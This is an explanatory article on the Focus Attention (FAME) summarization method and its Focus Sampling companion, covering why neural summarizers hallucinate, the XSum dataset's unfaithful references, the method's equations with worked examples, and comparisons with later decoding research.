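# Focus Attention, a 2021 method for faithful and diverse summarization by Rahul Aralikatte, Shashi Narayan and colleagues

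## Why neural summarizers add things the document does not say

Older summarization programs mostly copied whole sentences from the document. Neural summarizers write new sentences, and in doing so they often add names, dates or claims that the document does not contain. Focus Attention, or FAME, is meant to reduce these additions. As the program chooses each word of the summary, FAME raises the scores of words related to the part of the document the program is using at that point.

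Rahul Aralikatte, Shashi Narayan and colleagues introduced *Focus Attention* in 2021 at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics. Aralikatte, of the University of Copenhagen, worked on it as an intern at Google, with Narayan, Joshua Maynez and Sascha Rothe of Google Research and Ryan McDonald, who had left Google for the company ASAPP by publication. The team added the method to two existing summarizers and reported that the summaries were closer to human-written ones and more faithful to their documents. They also proposed a companion technique, Focus Sampling, for writing several different summaries of one document, and claimed that it reduced faithfulness less than the usual ways of sampling words at random.

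### How an encoder-decoder summarizer writes

Both of those summarizers are encoder-decoder networks. The program first splits the text into subword tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments, so a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens can represent almost any text. The encoder then turns each token of the document into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. Its layers mix information between tokens, so the vector for "Smith" in a news story can reflect that this Smith is a foreign minister.

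The decoder writes the summary one token at a time. At each step it combines a representation of the tokens already written with information from the document, which it obtains through attention: it computes a weight for every source token, with the weights summing to one, and takes the average of the encoder's vectors under those weights. Several layers repeat this. The last one produces a single vector, and multiplying that vector by a large matrix gives every vocabulary item a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of item v, then

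p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over every item u in the vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary held only three words, with logits of 5, 4 and 1. Their probabilities would be about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

Choosing the most probable token at every step can produce a poor sentence, so most summarizers use beam search. Beam search keeps a few partial summaries at a time (four in the Focus Attention study). It extends each with its most likely next tokens, keeps only the most probable results, and returns the best finished summary at the end.

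Neural summarizers learn from documents paired with human-written summaries. At each position in a summary, training adjusts the network to give a higher probability p to the token that the human wrote next. The loss is the average of −log p over those tokens, and it does not measure whether the document supports them.

### Why the decoder can override the source

The logits also do not show whether a word scores highly because the document contains it or because it usually follows the words just written. Modern decoders have learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow others, and Aralikatte and colleagues argue that this built-in language model can overwhelm the prediction. Everything the decoder takes from the document has to pass through that one final vector, where it competes with the influence of the words already written.

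Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, measured how often a summarizer's next token hardly depends on the source. They compared the next-token probabilities of BART, a summarizer of the same general design, with those of two models run without the article. One was the same summarizer, and the other was the language model it was trained from. On BBC news, all three gave nearly the same probabilities for 17.6% of token choices. For example, the summarizer produces "Khan" after "Sadiq" with or without an article about London's mayoral election.

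Nearly 70% of all choices did depend on the article. About half of the rest were prepositions and determiners, where ignoring the article does no harm, and "Khan" happened to be right. But a single wrong name makes a summary of twenty-odd words unfaithful, and a strong habit is most dangerous when the model is choosing a name. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has just written "Former goalkeeper" and favours "Jeremy" as the next word, although the document has "Nicky". Once the wrong name is in the summary, the model conditions every later token on it.

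### Faithful is not the same as true

A summary is faithful if the source document states or implies everything in it. Content that the document does not support is a hallucination, even if it is true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) divide hallucinations into two kinds. Their examples of both come from summaries of an article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, as when one system called Sadiq Khan, Goldsmith's likely Labour rival, a former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the document, as when another system renamed the candidate Nigel.

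Unsupported content can also be correct. Aralikatte and colleagues' running example is a 2010 BBC article about Australia expelling an Israeli diplomat over forged passports. The human-written summary links the passports to "the murder of a Hamas operative in Dubai". The article text includes the victim's name, Mahmoud al-Mabhouh, and where and when he died, but not the word "Hamas". Al-Mabhouh did belong to Hamas, so the summary is true, but it is unfaithful by the definition above.

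Researchers disagree about whether such additions are a fault. Maynez and colleagues would accept factual additions that improve the summary, since good human summarizers routinely draw on background knowledge. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, add that checking a summary only against its source is unfair to human writers, who more often add context on purpose, while language models more often make it up. The case for a stricter standard is that over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations in Maynez and colleagues' 2020 study were wrong, and someone who reads only the summary cannot tell which ones are correct.

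### A dataset whose own summaries are unfaithful

The passport article comes from XSum, the dataset used for most of the tests in the Focus Attention study. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built it from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. They split these at random into 204,045 for training, 11,332 for validation and 11,334 for testing. The articles average 431 words and the summaries 23. In the summaries, 36% of the words and 83% of the two-word sequences do not occur in the article. Copying a sentence from the article therefore does badly on XSum, so a system has to rephrase.

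The unfaithfulness comes from how the dataset was made. BBC articles often open with a one-sentence introduction by the journalist. Narayan and colleagues removed that sentence from the article and used it as the reference summary, the human-written text used to train and score a system. Journalists do not repeat everything from the introduction in the body, so removing it also removed some facts from the document. The passport article now begins with the foreign minister saying that "these" were not the actions of a friend, with no explanation of what "these" refers to.

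Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators each mark the words in summaries of 500 test articles that the articles did not support. In 76.9% of the human-written references, all three marked at least one word in common. Most of the unsupported content was extrinsic, and the researchers presumed it to be true. A network trained on such article-summary pairs learns to add specifics as journalists do, but without the knowledge that journalists draw on. The loss raises the probability of "Hamas" even when nothing in the document supports it.

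It is hard to tell how much of the systems' unfaithfulness comes from the references and how much from the demand for rephrasing. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, had people judge sentences from one summarizer trained separately on two datasets. On average, 95% of annotators called a sentence faithful when the summarizer was trained on CNN and Daily Mail stories, whose summaries stay close to the article's wording, and 61% did when it was trained on XSum. The datasets differ in both their references and how much rephrasing they demand, so this comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

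Larger language models still have this problem. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had small open models summarize XSum articles and used GPT-4o to check the results. GPT-4o flagged unsupported passages in 70% of summaries by the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and in 25% of those by the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues on five other datasets, human raters judged human summaries more faithful than those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models.

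### What the automatic scorers measure

Checking thousands of summaries by hand is expensive, so Aralikatte and colleagues relied on programs, each of which agrees only partly with human readers.

ROUGE measures word overlap between a summary and the human reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. None of these scores compares the summary with the document, so a summary of the passport article scores higher if it includes "Hamas".

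To compute the entailment score, a classifier estimates the probability that the document implies the summary. The classifier is trained on pairs of sentences to tell whether one follows from the other.

FEQA, the measure that Durmus and colleagues proposed, uses one program to turn statements in the summary into questions and a second to answer them from the document. The score measures how closely those answers match what the summary says.

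BERTFaithful, the Focus Attention study's own scorer, is a classifier trained on the 2020 annotations of 500 XSum articles and their human-written summaries. For each system, it gives the share of summaries it classifies as faithful and its average confidence that the summaries are faithful.

### Two earlier remedies

One way to keep a summary faithful to its source is to let the program copy words from the document. Abigail See and colleagues published the pointer-generator network, which does this, in 2017. At each step, it calculates how much to rely on its vocabulary and how much to copy from the document, favouring the words with the most attention. Another approach is to give the program a description of the document's topics. The summarizer that Narayan and colleagues published together with XSum uses a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together,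 to describe each document as a mixture of topics. The decoder receives this description as a vector at every step.

Maynez and colleagues included both in their 2020 study, along with a Transformer trained from scratch and one that started from BERT, a network already trained on large amounts of text. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked the same word as hallucinated.

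| Source of the summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Topic vectors | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| Transformer from scratch | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| Transformer started from BERT | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| Human references | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

The pointer-generator, which can copy words from the article, had the lowest rate of extrinsic hallucination but the highest rate of intrinsic hallucination. It took words from the article and combined them wrongly. Its summary of the Goldsmith story began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The article mentions UKIP, a rival party, only because Goldsmith hoped to win over its supporters. About a third of the words in an XSum summary do not appear in the article, so copying cannot supply them.

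The topic vectors did worse on outside material, with the highest extrinsic rate of the four systems, probably because a topic is too coarse. Knowing that an article is about British elections makes "mayor" and "candidate" more probable, but it does not help the model choose between Khan and Goldsmith. The vector also stays the same at every step, whichever part of the article the decoder is using, and the topic model that produces it does not learn from the summaries which words matter. Focus Attention also steers by topic, but it learns from the human summaries which words matter for a document, and it uses the decoder's attention to recompute at every step how strongly to favor each word in the vocabulary.

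## How Focus Attention changes the choice of each word

An ordinary decoder scores each vocabulary item using only its final vector. Aralikatte and colleagues add a second number to each score, which they compute directly from the encoder's vectors for the document. They call these added numbers the focus bias.

### From source tokens to a bias

Focus Attention passes the encoder's vector for each source token, x_i, through two new layers and obtains a score for every item in the vocabulary:

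t_xi = gelu(x_i W₁) W₂ E

The network learns the matrices W₁ and W₂ during training. W₁ expands the vector from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. The gelu function then leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero, and W₂ brings the vector back to 1,024 numbers. The decoder already uses the matrix E to turn its final vector into logits. Because the method reuses E, the new layers add only 8 million parameters to a network of 455 million.

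The result is about 50,000 scores for each source token, with high scores for words related to that token in its context. "Passports" might raise the score of "visa" as well as "passport". Focus Attention can therefore favour a word that the document never uses, which a copying mechanism cannot do.

The mean of these vectors over all n source tokens is the topic distribution, t_X = (1/n) Σ t_xi. It describes the document as a whole and stays the same at every step. (Despite the name, its entries are scores and do not sum to one.) The focus bias is a weighted mean of the same vectors:

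f_t = Σ a_t,i t_xi

Here a_t,i is the attention that the decoder's last layer gives to source token i while choosing the summary's t-th token. If the decoder spread its attention evenly, f_t would equal t_X. The next token then comes from

p = softmax(y_t E + f_t)

where y_t is the decoder's final vector. The name "Focus Attention" is a little misleading, since the method takes the attention weights as they are at each step and changes only the output scores.

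The last step in computing each t_xi is a multiplication by E, so adding the bias is the same as adding another 1,024-number vector to y_t before that multiplication. The logits still depend on only 1,024 numbers, so the method does not let the network produce more complicated patterns of word scores. It does give the encoder a shorter path to the output and provide a place to apply a second training signal.

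### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has four words and the decoder has just written "the killing of a militant in". The source has two tokens, "Dubai" with attention 0.8 and "passports" with attention 0.2. All the numbers are invented.

| | Dubai | London | passport | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder's logits | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability without the bias | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
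| Vector for source token "Dubai" | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Vector for source token "passports" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Focus bias | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Logits plus bias | 2.62 | 1.68 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Probability with the bias | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The bias for "Dubai" is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.62, which moves the word from second place to first. "Passport" loses probability even though its bias is positive, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the logit for "Dubai" rose more.

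If the attention weights were reversed, with 0.2 on "Dubai" and 0.8 on "passports", the same decoder logits would make "passport" the most likely word, with a probability of 0.41. A fixed topic vector cannot adjust the bias in this way from one step to the next. But a high enough decoder logit can outweigh the bias. If the logit for "London" had been 3.5, "London" would have had a probability of 0.69, against 0.24 for "Dubai".

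### Training the bias on human summaries

Nothing in these equations makes t_X describe what matters in a document. For that, Aralikatte and colleagues add a topic loss, which treats the human-written summary as a list of the words that matter. For each vocabulary item v, the sigmoid function σ turns the score t_X,v into a probability that the summary contains v. The loss penalizes wrong predictions:

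L_topic = −(1/|V|) Σ [s_v log σ(t_X,v) + (1 − s_v) log(1 − σ(t_X,v))]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary V, and s_v is 1 if the summary contains v and 0 otherwise. In the example above, t_X is (1.05, 0.15, 1.05, 0), which gives probabilities of 0.74, 0.54, 0.74 and 0.50. If the human summary mentioned Dubai and a passport but not London, training would raise the scores for "Dubai" and "passport" and lower the one for "London". A real summary contains about twenty of the 50,000 vocabulary items, so training has to push nearly all the scores well below zero.

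Words like "the" appear in almost every summary, so they would not help the network learn the topic. The researchers therefore count the most frequent tokens (500 of them for XSum) as absent even when the summary contains them. Training minimizes an equal mix of the topic loss and the usual next-token loss. The topic loss doesn't measure where in the summary a word belongs, so the network has to learn when to use each word from the next-token loss, through the attention weights.

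The team tested the method on two summarizers of the same size. RoBERTaS2S starts from RoBERTa, which was trained on large amounts of text, but its attention to the document starts from random values. PEGASUS was trained to generate important sentences missing from a document, so its attention to the document is trained as well. The versions with Focus Attention are called RobFAME and PegFAME. The table shows their word overlap with the human summaries on XSum, with and without the topic loss.

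| | RoBERTaS2S: ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | PEGASUS: ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base summarizer | 41.45 | 18.79 | 44.85 | 22.26 |
| With focus bias, no topic loss | 41.27 | 18.86 | 44.54 | 22.00 |
| With focus bias and topic loss | 42.15 | 19.68 | 45.31 | 22.75 |
| With the correct words given | 72.22 | 42.22 | 82.39 | 60.61 |

Adding the bias significantly improved both summarizers only when they were also trained with the topic loss, and even then by less than one point. The shorter path from encoder to output is evidently not enough by itself. The researchers did not train a summarizer with the topic loss but without the bias added to its logits, so some of the gain may come from the encoder learning to represent topics better rather than from the bias.

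For the last row, the researchers replaced the predicted topic distribution with the words of the human summary. ROUGE-1 rose by 30 points or more, so the decoder follows the bias when the bias is right, and the hard part is predicting the words. ROUGE-2, the score for word pairs, stayed far below ROUGE-1, so a summarizer given the right words can still combine them differently from the human writer. These scores don't measure faithfulness, because the researchers supplied the human summary's words, including any that the article does not support.

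### Learning from unfaithful summaries

Aralikatte and colleagues describe their bias as "less vulnerable to reference divergence issues", which arise when human summaries contain things that their documents do not. This is hard to reconcile with the topic loss, because most XSum summaries contain unsupported words and the topic loss trains the network to predict those words along with the rest. If the passport article were in the training set, "Hamas" would count as a correct answer. The article is in the test set, and the summaries by PegFAME and by PEGASUS without Focus Attention both mention "a Hamas militant".

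The claim makes more sense as a comparison with the pointer-generator, whose copying mechanism can supply only source words. The focus bias can learn to favour source words on one dataset and new words on another. The method also helped slightly with text editing, where most words stay the same. On DiscoFuse, a test of merging sentences, PegFAME matched the reference exactly in 67.8% of cases, against 67.4% for PEGASUS. Adapting to each dataset helps the model imitate many kinds of human summary, but its summaries can be unfaithful when the ones it imitates are.

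The topic loss has no obvious advantage over the ordinary loss in filtering out noise, though it arguably filters out some. The network cannot learn to predict details that journalists add and nobody could guess from the article, so those details get low scores. It can learn additions that regularly accompany a topic, such as "Hamas" in stories about Mossad and a killing in Dubai, but it also learns those from the ordinary loss.

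Work on other data suggests that the quality of the human summaries matters a great deal. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) describes a program that rewrites unsupported sentences in summaries of hospital stays. Summarizers trained on the rewritten versions were much more faithful than those trained on the originals, or on a set with the poor examples removed. A fair test of the claim would train Focus Attention and an ordinary summarizer on both original and corrected summaries, then compare how much faithfulness each loses with the originals. Aralikatte and colleagues did not run this test. In their ethics section, they write that the main failure mode is that a model can learn undesirable properties from its training summaries.

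### The right words in a false statement

The passport article also shows that a bias on single words cannot fix every error. Without Focus Attention, RoBERTaS2S wrote that "Australia has asked Australia to withdraw an Israeli diplomat" over a plot to kill "a Abu Dhabi militant". RobFAME correctly has Australia asking Israel, and it leaves out the militant. But it gives the reason as "after it admitted it used forged passports". Israel makes no such admission in the article, where an Australian police investigation blames the Israeli authorities and the Israeli government says there is no proof that it was behind the killing.

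The words are all on topic, but the sentence connects them wrongly. The focus bias gives each possible next word one number, with no separate term for whether "admitted" is true of the country already named in the sentence. That depends on the decoder. By Maynez and colleagues' definition, the false admission is an intrinsic hallucination, though this is only one summary.

Correcting words after the summary is finished runs into a similar problem. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a method that replaces unsupported names and numbers with ones from the article. When the replacement was wrong, an extrinsic hallucination became an intrinsic one. The paper also gives an example of a summary that correctly mentions three fugitives, although the number "three" never appears in the article. Whether a word occurs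 in the article is therefore not a reliable test of whether it is correct in the summary. Focus Attention can in principle favour "three", because it also scores related words that are not in the article.

### A similar bias without training

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, also add a bias to the logits, but they apply it to existing large language models without further training. They took the idea from text watermarking, which slightly raises the scores of chosen words so that a program can later recognize the text as machine-written. The arithmetic is very similar to that of Focus Attention, but they do not present their method as building on it.

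Their method raises only words that occur in the source. In its most elaborate version, which they call token-aware, the logit of such a word w increases by

Δ_t(w) = δ(D) × r_t(w) / (mean of r_t over all source words)

with r_t(w) = 0.6 α_t(w) + 0.4 s(w). The term α_t(w) is the attention that the model currently gives to all occurrences of w in the source. The term s(w) is the average similarity between the embedding of w, the vector that represents it inside the model, and those of the source's tokens. The overall strength δ(D) depends on how much the document matters. The researchers run the model with and without the document, measure on a scale from 0 to 1 how far the two sets of next-word probabilities differ, and set a stronger bias when the difference D is large.

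They also tested two simpler versions that don't use attention. The static one adds the same fixed amount to every source word, and the context-aware one adds δ(D) to each. The table compares all three with context-aware decoding (CAD) on 500 XSum articles. CAD is an earlier method that favours words whose probability rises when the model has the document. Each cell gives ROUGE-L, then FactKB, an automatic score for factual consistency.

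| | Mistral-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 16.57 / 39.22 | 13.96 / 26.91 | 12.92 / 45.77 |
| Static boosting | 14.66 / 54.25 | 13.77 / 54.38 | 12.46 / 66.33 |
| Context-aware boosting | 14.56 / 56.02 | 14.62 / 55.02 | 12.59 / 66.85 |
| Token-aware boosting | 14.75 / 48.69 | 15.25 / 37.91 | 13.23 / 55.29 |

All three versions had higher factual consistency than CAD on every model. The version with attention was always the least consistent of the three, by as much as 17 points, but its summaries overlapped slightly more with the human ones. It also took about nine seconds per article, compared with just over one for static boosting. The comparison leaves out the unmodified models, so it does not show how much any version improves on them.

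Three annotators rated the token-aware version as more faithful than CAD on samples of news summaries and answers to questions, with average scores of 4.31 and 3.82 out of 5. They did not rate the simpler versions, so their scores don't show whether attention helped.

Zhang and colleagues tested parts of the method by removing them, using Llama3-8B on CNN and Daily Mail stories. Removing attention lowered FactKB only from 94.31 to 93.74 and ROUGE-L from 35.81 to 35.60. Without the similarity term, FactKB fell to 66.84 and ROUGE-L to 4.45.

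The collapse could happen even if attention picked the right words, because the method divides each word's score by the average over all source words. Suppose a source has 200 distinct words and one of them receives half the attention. Without the similarity term, that word's bias becomes 100 times δ(D), enough to outweigh everything else that affects the choice of word. The similarity term keeps the largest values down by giving every word a share of the total. Focus Attention doesn't have this problem because its bias is a weighted mean, which can't exceed the highest score any source token gives the word.

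### Is attention a good guide?

Both methods assume that attention shows which part of the document the model is using. In *HAVE*, Tong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call raw attention "a poor proxy" for what determines the next word. Attention averages transformed copies of the tokens' vectors, known as value vectors, so a token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) had already made this point and proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the transformed vector. They used the product to work out which German word a translation system was using for each English one. In the best layer, the error rate was 41.4%, compared with 47.7% for the weights alone.

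Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, studied attention from decoder to source, the kind that Focus Attention uses. When the next word followed from those already written, as "gentlemen" follows "ladies and", their translation system often put most of its attention on the final full stop or the end-of-sentence marker. At least one of these had a value vector of almost zero, so the decoder in effect used little of the source.

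This could be a problem for Focus Attention, because f_t uses the attention weights without the value vectors. If 60% of the attention goes to a full stop, the decoder takes little from the document, yet 60% of the focus bias comes from the full stop's vocabulary vector. This would happen when the decoder is relying on the words it has already written, as with "Khan" after "Sadiq". The problem is less serious because the network learns its vocabulary vectors together with the attention, so it can learn to give the full stop a harmless one. Also, in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's system, this pattern affected 49% of prepositions and similar words but only 16% of proper names, where a mistake does more damage.

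In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) detect hallucinations from attention sinks, tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention. They interpret a strong sink as a sign that the model has moved from using its input to relying on what it learned in training. If they are right, attention is least informative about the document when the model has stopped using it, which is also when a correction would help most.

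Still, the attention weights contain a good deal of information about which words a model uses. In *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to pick out the words in a passage that a model had used to answer a question. Given only the attention weights, the classifier ranked a used word above an unused one more than 99% of the time. However, it used the weights from every layer, while Focus Attention uses only those from the last. The study also offers some support for biasing the output. In 43% of the model's wrong answers, the correct first token was among its second to fourth choices, so a small increase in that token's score might be enough for the model to choose it.

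Tong and colleagues' results suggest that the flaw in raw attention is real but fairly small. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, their full method raised the share of exactly correct answers by 2.3 to 3.2 percentage points over ordinary decoding, depending on the model. Removing the correction for value vectors lowered that share by 0.4 to 1.1 points. When they also stopped adjusting the importance of different parts of the attention mechanism to each question, the method still beat ordinary decoding by 1.3 to 2.5 points.

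## How Focus Sampling produces several summaries, and what the variety costs

A document can have many good summaries. One reader of the passport article may care about the diplomat and another about the killing in Dubai, and an editor may want a few versions to choose from. Beam search does not help much, because it returns the same sentence every time. Aralikatte and colleagues attribute the lack of variety partly to the training data. XSum has only one human summary per article, so training gives a network no examples of equally good alternatives.

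Narayan, Simões and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Well-Composed Text is Half Done! Composition Sampling for Diverse Conditional Generation* that extra summaries are useful only if they are also faithful.

### Drawing each word at random

The usual way to get variety is to draw each token at random according to its probability. Drawing from the whole vocabulary works badly, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together have a real chance of producing nonsense. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This set is smaller when a few tokens hold most of the probability.

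In the invented example above, Focus Attention gave "Dubai" a probability of 0.59, "London" 0.23, "passport" 0.13 and "the" 0.04. Top-k sampling with k = 2 would keep the first two and rescale them to 0.72 and 0.28. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 would keep the first three. Either way, about a quarter of the summaries would place the killing in London, although the model's first choice was right. The chance of an error also grows with each sampled word. If each of 25 sampled words had a 2% chance of being wrong, about 40% of summaries would contain at least one wrong word.

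### One random draw per summary

Focus Sampling makes its random choice once, before the summary begins:

1. The network reads the document and computes the topic distribution t_X, which it has learned to match to the words of human summaries.
2. The program draws a set V_k of k tokens at random from t_X, so tokens with high scores are more likely to get in.
3. It adds F, the 500 most frequent tokens in XSum, so that the decoder always has words like "the" and "of".
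4. At every step, the decoder computes its logits and focus bias as usual, but each token outside these two sets gets a probability of zero.
5. Beam search looks for the most probable summary that uses only the remaining tokens.

In symbols, the probability of token v at step t is

p(v) = softmax(y_t E + f_t)_v if v is in V_k ∪ F, and 0 otherwise.

To produce another summary, the program draws a new set and starts again. Two different sets can lead to the same sentence if both contain the words that beam search prefers. The 2021 paper does not explain how the scores in t_X become probabilities for the draw, or whether the same token can be drawn twice.

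This is much stricter than the focus bias. A high decoder logit can outweigh a low bias, but it can't restore a word that wasn't sampled. Suppose the set in the example contained "London" and "passport" but not "Dubai". "London" would then be the most probable next word, and beam search would probably use it. Leaving out the right word can therefore cause a hallucination, even when every word in the set is on topic.

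### Ten summaries of each article

Aralikatte and colleagues used each method to generate ten summaries of every article in the XSum test set. They used k = 10,000 for Focus Sampling, about a fifth of the vocabulary, k = 640 for top-k sampling, and p = 0.95 for nucleus sampling. They also combined the methods by first drawing a vocabulary and then drawing each word from it at random.

The table gives the average number of different summaries among the ten. Distinct-N is the number of different N-word sequences as a percentage of all such sequences. The beam search rows come from a separate test and are for a single summary with the full vocabulary.

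| | Different summaries | Distinct-1 / 2 / 3 | ROUGE-L | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RobFAME** | | | | |
| Beam search | 1 | – | 34.8 | 41.3 |
| Focus Sampling | 1.61 | 3.5 / 22.4 / 43.9 | 31.0 | 34.3 |
| Top-k | 9.99 | 2.3 / 25.0 / 58.1 | 25.7 | 20.3 |
| Nucleus | 9.99 | 4.1 / 30.7 / 63.2 | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| Focus + top-k | 9.99 | 2.1 / 20.3 / 51.8 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| Focus + nucleus | 9.98 | 1.9 / 18.4 / 48.2 | 25.8 | 25.9 |
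| **PegFAME** | | | | |
| Beam search | 1 | – | 37.5 | 44.8 |
| Focus Sampling | 2.77 | 2.4 / 16.5 / 34.2 | 30.3 | 33.6 |
| Top-k | 9.98 | 1.9 / 23.2 / 55.5 | 29.0 | 28.5 |
| Nucleus | 9.99 | 3.8 / 30.4 / 63.1 | 27.0 | 23.2 |
| Focus + top-k | 8.99 | 2.8 / 23.0 / 54.7 | 24.4 | 22.8 |
| Focus + nucleus | 9.98 | 2.6 / 20.8 / 50.9 | 25.3 | 24.8 |

Focus Sampling had the best ROUGE-L and entailment scores of the methods that aim at variety, and the researchers conclude that it is the better way to produce diverse and faithful summaries. But it produced very little variety. Ten attempts with RobFAME gave fewer than two different summaries on average, and the entailment score was still 7 points lower than with beam search. PegFAME gave nearly three different summaries, and its entailment score was 11 points lower than with beam search.

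The Distinct-N scores make Focus Sampling look more varied than it is. If an average of only 1.61 of every ten summaries are distinct, at most about 16% of their three-word sequences can be distinct, yet the table lists 43.9%. The researchers must have counted distinct sequences across articles, probably once for each of the ten runs, and then averaged the results. Distinct-N therefore rises when a system uses different words for different articles, and it is almost no guide to how much two summaries of the same article differ.

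### Beam search against random draws

Unlike the methods it is compared with, Focus Sampling restricts the vocabulary to topical words and uses beam search. Either difference could explain its higher entailment scores. Beam search makes summaries more faithful even without a topical vocabulary, as Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* by changing only the decoding. When they ran PEGASUS on XSum, an automatic checker, DAE, flagged factual errors in 76% of summaries from nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 and 66% of those from beam search. On CNN and Daily Mail stories, human raters found no error in 98% of the sentences that another summarizer, BART, generated with beam search, compared with 81.5% for nucleus sampling.

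The combined runs in the 2021 study are a better test of the topical vocabulary, because they draw each word at random both with and without it. For RobFAME, the vocabulary raised entailment from 20.3 to 24.3 with top-k sampling and from 18.0 to 25.9 with nucleus sampling. For PegFAME, it raised entailment by only 1.6 points with nucleus sampling and lowered it by 5.7 with top-k. In the three cases where entailment rose, the Distinct-2 and Distinct-3 scores fell clearly, so some of the gain may come from less varied wording. Those two scores hardly changed for PegFAME with top-k sampling.

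The settings also put the rival methods at a disadvantage. The researchers took k = 640 and p = 0.95 from Holtzman and colleagues, who had used them to continue web pages with GPT-2, a language model. That task allows many different continuations, and the aim was text as varied as human writing. Holtzman and colleagues treat summarization as a different kind of task, because the input tightly limits the output, and they note that most systems for it use beam search. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.5 raised PEGASUS's ROUGE-L on XSum from 33.8 to 37.9, compared with 39.4 for beam search, and cut the share of summaries with errors from 76% to 70%.

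Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, argue that a fair comparison of decoding methods measures quality at equal diversity. They express the goal as

G = Q + λH

where Q is the average human rating of the outputs, H is their entropy (a measure of how unpredictable they are), and λ is the value that the task places on variety. For summarization, λ should be small. They tried five settings of each method on GPT-2 and collected over 38,000 ratings. The methods did about equally well when variety mattered most, and nucleus sampling did best when quality did. A similar test of Focus Sampling would lower p until nucleus sampling also gave two or three different summaries in ten, and then compare entailment. Aralikatte and colleagues tried only one setting of each rival, so their table can't settle which method is better.

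### A smaller vocabulary makes summaries less faithful

In another test, the researchers removed the randomness and restricted the decoder to the k highest-scoring tokens of t_X and the frequent tokens. Beam search then produced one summary per article.

| Tokens allowed | RobFAME: ROUGE-1 | Entailment | PegFAME: ROUGE-1 | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.9 | 27.1 | 24.3 | 20.8 |
| 100 | 33.6 | 30.3 | 27.8 | 24.1 |
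| 200 | 36.0 | 32.4 | 31.1 | 27.0 |
| 500 | 38.3 | 35.8 | 35.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 39.6 | 37.3 | 37.4 | 33.6 |
| 10,000 | 41.6 | 40.7 | 42.8 | 40.2 |
| All (about 50,000) | 42.2 | 41.3 | 45.3 | 44.8 |

Entailment fell each time the list of topical words was shortened, so keeping to topical words was not enough to make a summary faithful. A short list leaves out words the decoder needs, and the decoder then builds a sentence from the words that remain. With a list of 50 tokens, RobFAME's summary of the passport article ends with "the so-called Arab Arab State".

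In the table, a random set of 10,000 tokens did much worse than the top 10,000. With the random set, RobFAME scored close to its results for the top 500 tokens, and PegFAME almost matched its results for the top 1,000. For the passport article, each model even wrote one sentence that was identical in the two tests. If a token can be drawn more than once, the random set may have scored lower because 10,000 draws give far fewer than 10,000 different tokens. Otherwise, the draws may include many irrelevant tokens and miss many useful ones.

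How often the draws lead to a new summary depends on the shape of t_X. In RobFAME, a few tokens score far above the rest, while in PegFAME the scores decline more gradually. The slope from the first token to the hundredth averaged 1.25 for RobFAME and 0.45 for PegFAME. The researchers think the difference comes from pretraining. RobFAME learns its attention to the document together with its focus layers, so the two complement each other. In PegFAME, they describe a "push-pull effect" between the pretrained attention and the new layers. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

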